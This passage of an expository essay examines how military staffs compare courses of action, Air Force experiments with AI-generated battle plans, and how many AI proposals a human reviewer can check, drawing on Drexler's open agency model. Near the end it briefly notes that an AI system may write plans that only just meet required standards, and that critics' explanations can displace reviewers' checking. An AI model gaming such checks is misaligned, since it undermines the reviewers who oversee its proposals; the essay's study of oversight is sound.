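Suppress also wins under the original weights if the staff uses scores instead of ranks. If the best figure on each criterion gets 100 points, the worst gets 0 and the others are scaled in proportion, the weighted totals are 420 for Rush, 500 for Suppress and 180 for Deceive. Ranks, like the majority rule, hide how close Rush and Suppress are on speed. Suppress arrives one hour after Rush and three hours before Deceive, but ranking counts each gap as one place.

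Even the last-place plan can affect which plan wins. With a weight of 3 for protection, Suppress beats Rush by 14 to 15. If the staff removes Deceive, which came last, and ranks the other two again, Rush wins by 11 to 13. This happens because Rush was third on protection, behind Deceive, but is second once Deceive is gone. Scoring plans instead of ranking them avoids this problem only if the staff sets the scale in advance rather than fitting it to the plans being compared.

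Army Chemical Review (2016), a professional magazine for the Army's chemical specialists, warned about badly chosen weights. In its example, plan A ranks first on the most important criterion and plan B ranks first on the least important. Each plan's ranks add up to 3 points, and the lower total wins, so they tie. Doubling the weight of the most important criterion makes A the winner by 4 to 5, while doubling the weight of the least important makes B the winner by the same score.

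The magazine also prints a matrix with weights of 6, 3 and 2, in which plan A ranks first on the heaviest criterion and plan B ranks first on the other two. The lower total wins, so A beats B by 16 to 17. With only two plans, ranks can differ by only one place, so the criterion weighted 6 always outweighs the other two combined. The staff fills in the whole matrix but reaches the same choice as it would under the lexicographic rule.

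The U.S. Army has made mistakes with weights too. In April 2016 it changed *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), the manual that then contained its planning instructions, and said the change "corrects errors in how to weight evaluation criteria".

Brender wants staffs to compare plans on measured quantities and suggests showing the commander the numbers where they help. His criteria are the most serious risks to the operation, and risks to the mission always weigh more than risks to the troops. He advises against using anything the staff can't measure, such as public sentiment or the enemy's resolve, because combat can affect these only indirectly, for example by destroying equipment. But staffs following this advice would find it hard to include the political considerations in the Marine Corps script, however much they matter.

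### What staffs do in practice

Brender describes staffs that habitually write the one plan their commander has already asked for and add "two throwaways". Someone who saw only the finished matrix would think the staff had weighed three plans. Throwaways also affect the ranks, so if a staff had two serious plans and one throwaway, the throwaway could change which serious plan won.

Pitts saw staffs try to shorten the process. Most had just formed and were going through it for the first or second time. They rushed into developing courses of action, although the 2022 edition of FM 5-0 proposes 30 percent of the available time for analysing the mission and 20 percent for developing them. War games usually took place in the middle of the night, and participants soon answered "no change" whenever their turn came.

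Staffs sometimes plan poorly even when they have enough time. One airborne battalion wrote its orders for seizing an airfield weeks before the exercise. The staff planned the parachute drop in detail, but then drew only a route to the airfield and a circle around it. After the exercise, Pitts asked the commander and staff to draw the plan they wished they had used, and they produced a much better one in 15 minutes. Hindsight helped, but they evidently had the skill to plan better.

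Larger headquarters also skip steps. Harrell reports that trainers often see a division's planners develop a plan and pass it on for targeting without war-gaming it. Other divisions try to develop and analyse courses of action in a single meeting, which fails because the analysis needs a finished plan. Harrell estimates that a properly manned planning team needs about two days for the whole process, and calls doing it all every day "not realistic, especially for multiple courses of action".

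Staffs also neglect some attributes. Scott (2024) writes in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* that in inexperienced battalions one main planner typically does the work and concentrates on movement and manoeuvre. Pitts found that staffs usually planned manoeuvre and artillery well but gave too little detail on most other functions. He describes mortars running out of ammunition because nobody had decided what should trigger the next delivery. A matrix that compares such plans on speed and firepower would not reveal this problem.

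These accounts come from people whose job is to find faults in exercises, and none includes a count of how many staffs skip the comparison. They describe nearly the same problems, but we can't tell from them how common those problems are in real operations.

### One plan at a time

Some researchers think the procedure prescribes the wrong approach. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collects studies of how people decide in real settings, where conditions keep changing and goals are often unclear. It grew out of a workshop that the Army's own research institute sponsored.

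In Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, experienced people recognise a situation as typical, which brings a typical course of action to mind. They imagine how it would unfold and carry it out if it seems likely to work. Otherwise, they adjust it or think of another. Like someone who satisfices, they may never compare two options.

Orasanu and Connolly, in the book's first chapter, adapt an example from Klein. A fire commander sees through a basement window that a laundry chute is burning and sends his crew to the first and second floors to put the fire out from above. When he learns that it has reached the fourth floor, he calls for another unit and tells his crew to search for people instead. Everyone gets out, but the building is gutted. A researcher who described this as a comparison of options would have to suppose that the commander listed possibilities, such as wetting the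 roof or protecting the buildings next door, and scored each one. Orasanu and Connolly argue that this description leaves out much of what he did, which was to keep revising his view of the fire.

The example illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because nobody can tell whether the commander would have done better by comparing two plans at the start. He also had minutes to act, whereas Harrell's division planners often have two days.

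In *Understanding Problem Solving Strategies*, a report for the same Army institute, Pounds and Fallesen (1994) also argued that exhaustive comparison is not a sufficient model of real tactical decisions. They sorted 66 strategies from earlier research into three classes: managing information, controlling progress and making choices. The third class includes compensatory and noncompensatory rules and ways of limiting the number of options. They warned that strategies designed to find the best answer are often brittle, because a small change in conditions can make them much less useful.

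The catalogue can't show which of the 66 strategies officers use, because Pounds and Fallesen took them from published studies, most of which used restricted laboratory tasks. They called for research on how often people use each strategy and how well it works.

### Is comparison worth the trouble?

Klein's model depends on experience, and Pitts's staffs had little. Experience can also mislead. Pitts warns that officers who have been through six desert exercises will plan the seventh as if it were in the desert too, even when it takes place among the hills and narrow routes of southern Germany. They will match the exercise to the wrong typical situation. A second plan that differs in substance might expose the mistake, though a staff with only desert experience could easily write three plans that all assume desert terrain.

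In defence, Brender argues that the rejected plans are useful. If conditions change, the staff can turn one of them into a branch plan, a prepared alternative for the same mission. Another can serve as a deception plan, which is believable because it could have worked. Payne likewise saw having a second choice ready as an advantage of full weighing.

This argument supports developing several good plans, but it doesn't require a matrix. A commander could choose among three serious plans by instinct and still have two in reserve. The argument also doesn't support the common practice of adding throwaway plans, because a plan nobody expected to work makes a poor fallback.

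Kuczynski (2023) defends the whole procedure in *Military Decision-Making Process* as a systematic way to think critically and creatively, and adds that staffs need time and training to master it. Pitts also blames many failures on lack of practice. If they are right, better-trained staffs should skip fewer steps. Klein's account suggests instead that officers will feel less need to compare options as they gain experience. Trainers could test these predictions by recording whether experienced staffs develop more serious alternatives than new ones when both have enough time.

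### Plans by the hundred

AI systems can now supply the serious alternatives that staffs often lack the time to write. In 2025 the US Air Force tested this in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The figures below are the Air Force's own initial results.

In the DASH-2 experiment, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build software that matches weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software gave recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than teams of people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

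Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, who gave a different comparison. He said people wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. The tools were about 400 times as fast per option but produced only about three times as many options, so the two comparisons evidently count different things.

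Some of the machines' plans would not have worked. Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people, which is compatible with Claude's account because people's plans can fail too. But at the same error rate, more plans require more checking. In one case Henley mentions, 70 percent of recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised the figure above 90 percent. At 70 percent, someone checking 300 options for a problem would have to find 90 bad ones.

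In autumn 2025, DASH-3 covered whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft to other bases. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the machines generated options in less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's options, 97 percent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the people's.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, listed several reservations in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress with unfamiliar problems. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, which people often forgot or misremembered, while the company behind the best tool had converted all the material into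 a form its software could use. The 97 percent is also for the best of several tools, whereas the 48 percent is for people in general.

The Army took its own system, COA-GPT, to its largest experimental exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The programme manager told the military news service DVIDS that the system lets leaders generate and compare options. Soldiers can draw on a shared map to show it what they want. The DVIDS report includes no test results, and the developers have deferred the question of how generative AI changes the work of planning staffs.

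These published accounts don't describe how commanders chose among the machines' options. The DASH-2 demonstrations measured speed, quantity and quality. An Air Force research unit also collected data on operators' performance and workload, so the unit may have evidence that Henley doesn't report. The DASH-3 viability figures concern screening, since they show how many plans could work but not which is best. A commander with 300 viable plans would still have to reduce them to a consideration set small enough for a matrix.

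Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that some of the machines' plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave operators a good starting point. If operators improved one plan until it seemed good enough, they were working much as Klein describes, even though the machine could have given them many more to compare.

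## How many AI proposals can a reviewer weigh in full?

The Air Force's tools wrote far more plans than a staff could, but people still had to choose among them. Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends a similar division of work as a way to use advanced AI safely. His open agency model uses separate systems, whereas AI safety research has often imagined a single powerful agent that has its own goals, plans in private and then acts. Some of the systems receive a goal as a prompt and propose many different plans, others criticise and compare the plans, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps with a fixed budget and schedule. He has in mind large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug.

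Some of the safety benefits don't depend on how carefully anyone chooses. People can inspect a written plan more easily than one hidden inside an agent, and a budget limits what each system can do. But Drexler also expects people to keep directing the systems, and he assumes the systems will usually, but not always, do roughly what people intend. If the critics overlook a danger, the reviewer (the person who chooses among or approves the proposals) has to notice it and reject the plan. A reviewer who approves whatever the critics rank first can't provide that protection.

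A reviewer can reject a dangerous plan without weighing it in full. A hospital manager who checks whether staff could undo a changeover can veto an irreversible one without comparing its cost with that of any other plan. Choosing the best plan takes more work, because any score might change the result. Drexler doesn't specify how many plans should reach the reviewer.

### Adding up the scores is the quick part

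By the formula given earlier, weighing plans in full takes six to seven elementary operations for each score in the table. Three plans with four attributes take 78 operations, and ten plans with ten attributes take 620. At the speeds Bettman and colleagues measured, a reviewer would spend about one minute on the first table and about nine on the second.

These times illustrate the effort involved and are not a measured limit. They come from seven people who compared at most six options on four attributes. Someone facing a hundred scores may slow down, make more mistakes or skip some, and a reviewer with a decision aid doesn't need to do the arithmetic.

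The laboratory tasks also left out most of a reviewer's work. Participants could take every score as true, and the researchers had chosen the attributes. A reviewer has to find out whether the AI system's scores are right and whether an important attribute is missing. If checking one score takes c minutes, a table with o options and a attributes takes

total time = time to weigh + o × a × c

The checking times below are invented. Thirty seconds might be enough to look up a price, two minutes to read a test result, and ten minutes to repeat a calculation. The last row uses the Air Force experiment's figure of roughly 300 solutions per problem.

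| Plans × attributes | No checking | 30 seconds per score | 2 minutes per score | 10 minutes per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 1 minute | 7 minutes | 25 minutes | 2 hours |
| 8 × 8 | 6 minutes | 38 minutes | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 × 10 | 9 minutes | 59 minutes | 3.5 hours | 17 hours |
| 300 × 4 | 1.8 hours | 12 hours | 42 hours | 202 hours |

A reviewer with one hour who trusts every score could weigh about 170 plans on four attributes. If checking each score takes two minutes, the reviewer has time for only seven plans on four attributes, or three plans on eight. The number of plans a reviewer can weigh therefore depends much more on how long checking takes than on how fast people can multiply.

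Reviewers can save time by checking only some of the scores, but a larger table is more likely to contain an error. If each score has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that every score is correct is 54 percent for a table of 12 scores and less than 1 percent for a table of 100.

Errors also make the winning plan look better than it is. Suppose the plans' true totals and the errors in those totals are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan that looks best out of three is then overrated by 6 points on average, and the one that looks best out of ten by 11. The reviewer still gains from having ten plans, because the apparent winner's true value is also higher on average. But it makes sense to check the leading plan first, which takes only ten checks in the ten-by-ten table. That won't find a good plan whose scores are wrongly low, and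 checking scores won't reveal a missing attribute.

Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, argues that software engineers already face this imbalance because AI tools speed up writing code more than people can speed up reviewing it, and that additional output may eventually take more time than it saves. The paper is mostly argument, based on Garousi's own projects and eight sources, seven of them practitioners' blogs, posts and similar writing. Engineers on one of the projects reported having to sort through long answers that contained several alternative versions. The paper's graph of productivity falling as the burden grows is an illustration and contains no measurements. Garousi recommends setting a fixed amount of time for review. A team that knew how long checking takes could also use that limit to work out how many proposals to request.

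### People choosing among AI outputs

*Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a reviewer's task. In it, 156 students tried to choose the best drone from sets of 2, 8 and 16 AI-generated designs. The students included 29 drone hobbyists, and most of the rest were studying engineering design. They saw each set as pictures, as seven performance figures with a chart, and as both together. The table shows how many chose the best design, corrected for guessing as described earlier.

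| Designs shown | Correct, figures only | After correction | Correct, figures and pictures | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 28% |
| 8 | 48% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 16 | 41% | 37% | 24% | 19% |

With figures alone, accuracy fell sharply between two designs and eight, then only slightly between eight and sixteen. Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger sets overwhelmed people, and recommend showing fewer designs at once. But each set belonged to a different design problem, and the problem with two designs was much easier. Its better drone could hover for twice as long, lift nearly twice as much, and was cheaper, so the students hardly had to trade anything off. In the two larger sets, the best design was one of the more expensive. The drop in accuracy may therefore be due as much to the conflict between cost and performance as to the number of designs.

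The standard for the best design is also debatable. It gave equal weight to hover time, cost, maximum lift, and lift minus the drone's own weight, so lift in effect counted twice. A student who cared more about cost could make a sensible choice that still counted as wrong.

The pictures lowered accuracy in every set. More than a third of the students who had picked the better of the two designs from the figures alone switched to the more conventional-looking one when they also saw both pictures. One student wrote that asymmetrical designs "were immediately ruled out", so this student eliminated designs on an attribute that wasn't in the table of figures. Some of these students may have been right to doubt the figures, since the researchers had told them to use their own engineering judgment and the simulator could have missed practical problems. Most participants finished the survey within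 40 minutes, but the published results don't include the time for each choice.

*HiLDe* (2025) measured how long programmers spent before accepting AI output. The 18 programmers used two coding assistants built on the same model. One offered up to five complete versions of the code. The other, also called HiLDe, highlighted places in a single version where the model could have generated different code and explained the alternatives.

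| | Up to five whole versions | Explained choices within one version |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds before accepting a suggestion | 36 | 76 |
| Security flaws in the finished code | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Confidence that the code was correct, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Programmers struggled to see how the five versions differed, and some thought a pattern was more likely to be correct if it appeared in several of them. For storing passwords, the assistant suggested only an insecure method, so comparing its versions more carefully wouldn't have helped. A set of proposals from one model may give the reviewer more to read without offering a real alternative. *HiLDe* compares two kinds of display and doesn't vary the number of versions, so it can't show whether two versions would have worked better than five.

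In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) had 50 people choose their favourite from sets of eight posters, made by hand to imitate the display of an image generator. When the posters varied widely in style, people chose one of the two in the middle of the range 56 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. This fits the compromise effect and suggests that people may pass over the unusual proposals in a varied set. When the posters were similar, the figure was 34 percent, but the difference is hard to interpret because the similar sets had four posters in the middle and Chen and Jiao counted only two of them.

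None of these studies measures the number of AI proposals at which people stop weighing them in full. Xu and colleagues mention Miller's figure of about seven, but that is a limit on memory, and their participants had the designs in front of them.

### Screening ideas by the thousand

Companies that run idea contests were already receiving large numbers of proposals before AI systems began to write them. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, describe human judgment as a bottleneck that AI can make worse. Evaluators tend to distrust new ideas and rely more on quick impressions when they have many to read. AI systems add to the number of ideas and write them so fluently that people may mistake good prose for a good idea. The paper offers a framework based on earlier research and has no new data.

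In *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening* (2025), Yang, Borah and colleagues tested a way to reduce the number of ideas reviewers have to read. They took 74,436 ideas from 153 advertising and product contests and combined a language model's ratings with past expert ratings to predict which ideas the sponsors would select as finalists. Reviewers who worked down a ranking based on these predictions would have found every finalist after reading 28.4 percent fewer ideas than if they had sorted them by average expert score.

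Most of the saving came from weighting the experts' ratings better, and the language model contributed little. The ideas came from people, so the result may not carry over to proposals written by AI. The standard was the sponsors' selections, so the study can't show whether they had overlooked better ideas. The saving is also small compared with the number of ideas AI can add. If the number of ideas rises by 40 percent, reviewers are back to reading as many as before.

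AI systems can also screen proposals before a reviewer sees them. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) tests this on 5,783 research proposals generated by five AI models. Each screener ranked the proposals and discarded the lowest-ranked ones. A model trained on the outcomes of past proposals kept many more of the best ones than language models that were only prompted to judge them. A screener can be accurate about most proposals and still discard an exceptional one, which matters most when the reviewer wants a single winner.

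Explaining the screener's advice may not help people catch such mistakes. De Freitas and colleagues describe a 2026 field experiment by Lane and colleagues in which an AI system recommended whether to pass or reject each idea. When it gave reasons, evaluators followed its advice more often, especially its advice to reject, but were no better at telling when it was wrong. They also engaged less with the ideas. Evaluators who received recommendations without reasons made better decisions than people working alone. In an open agency, the critics' explanations might replace the reviewer's own checking, but withholding them would leave the reviewer less able to question the critics.

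### Four ways to reduce the load

Checking ten plans on ten attributes each takes three hours and 20 minutes if each score takes two minutes. The table shows how four methods would reduce this time.

| Method | Scores each person checks | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | 100 | 209 |
| Show three plans instead of ten | 30 | 63 |
| Combine the ten attributes into four | 40 | 84 |
| Require a pass on two attributes, which four plans achieve | 52 | 108 |
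| Have five people check two attributes each | 20 | 49 |

Designers already limit the number of proposals informally. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a study that gave developers only one solution from each of three models, to avoid overwhelming them.

The drawback is that whoever picks the three plans makes much of the decision. If the ten plans' true values have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three picked at random is worth about 7 points less on average than the best of all ten. A good screener loses less, but the reviewer can't see which plans it removed. If the same model both proposes and ranks plans, its blind spots can affect both steps. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) adds that when many people rely on one model for both, their selections become correlated. Drexler asks for diverse and independent critics, which should reduce this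 risk.

Showing very few plans can also encourage people to accept the first one. Developers in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) thought seeing several solutions could reduce two of the fifteen biases they discussed. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises against offering too many options, and suggests selecting the most likely one by default where appropriate, so that people don't have to read the rest. Such a default defeats the purpose of asking a reviewer to choose, though it may suit a messaging app.

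Proposals are easier to compare when someone merges their ten attributes into four, such as safety, cost, speed and reversibility. But a safety score of 55 may be the average of 55 for patients and 55 for staff, or of 95 for patients and 15 for staff. The reviewer can't tell which without looking at the separate scores, and whoever set their weights has already decided how to trade patient safety against staff safety. Grouping saves time only if the reviewer checks the four combined scores and trusts the ten underneath.

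**Must-pass attributes.** An organisation can decide in advance that every plan must meet certain standards, such as a legal limit or a way to undo the change. This works well when no strength elsewhere could justify a failure. When the standard is only a preference, it rejects plans that narrowly fail it but that the reviewer would have chosen after weighing everything, as the cost cutoff did with plan C. An AI system with access to the standards may also write plans that only just meet them, and the reviewer may treat every plan that passes as equally safe.

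Reviewers can divide the attributes among themselves. Five people can check two attributes each in 40 minutes, and one of them can then weigh the results in about nine minutes. The total work stays the same, but each person sees only part of every plan. If one person checks speed and another checks reversibility, neither may notice that a slow changeover is harmful only when staff can't undo it. They may also use the scale differently, so that one person's 70 means the same as another's 50. Since each person is assigned two attributes from the list, nobody is responsible for noticing an attribute the list leaves out.
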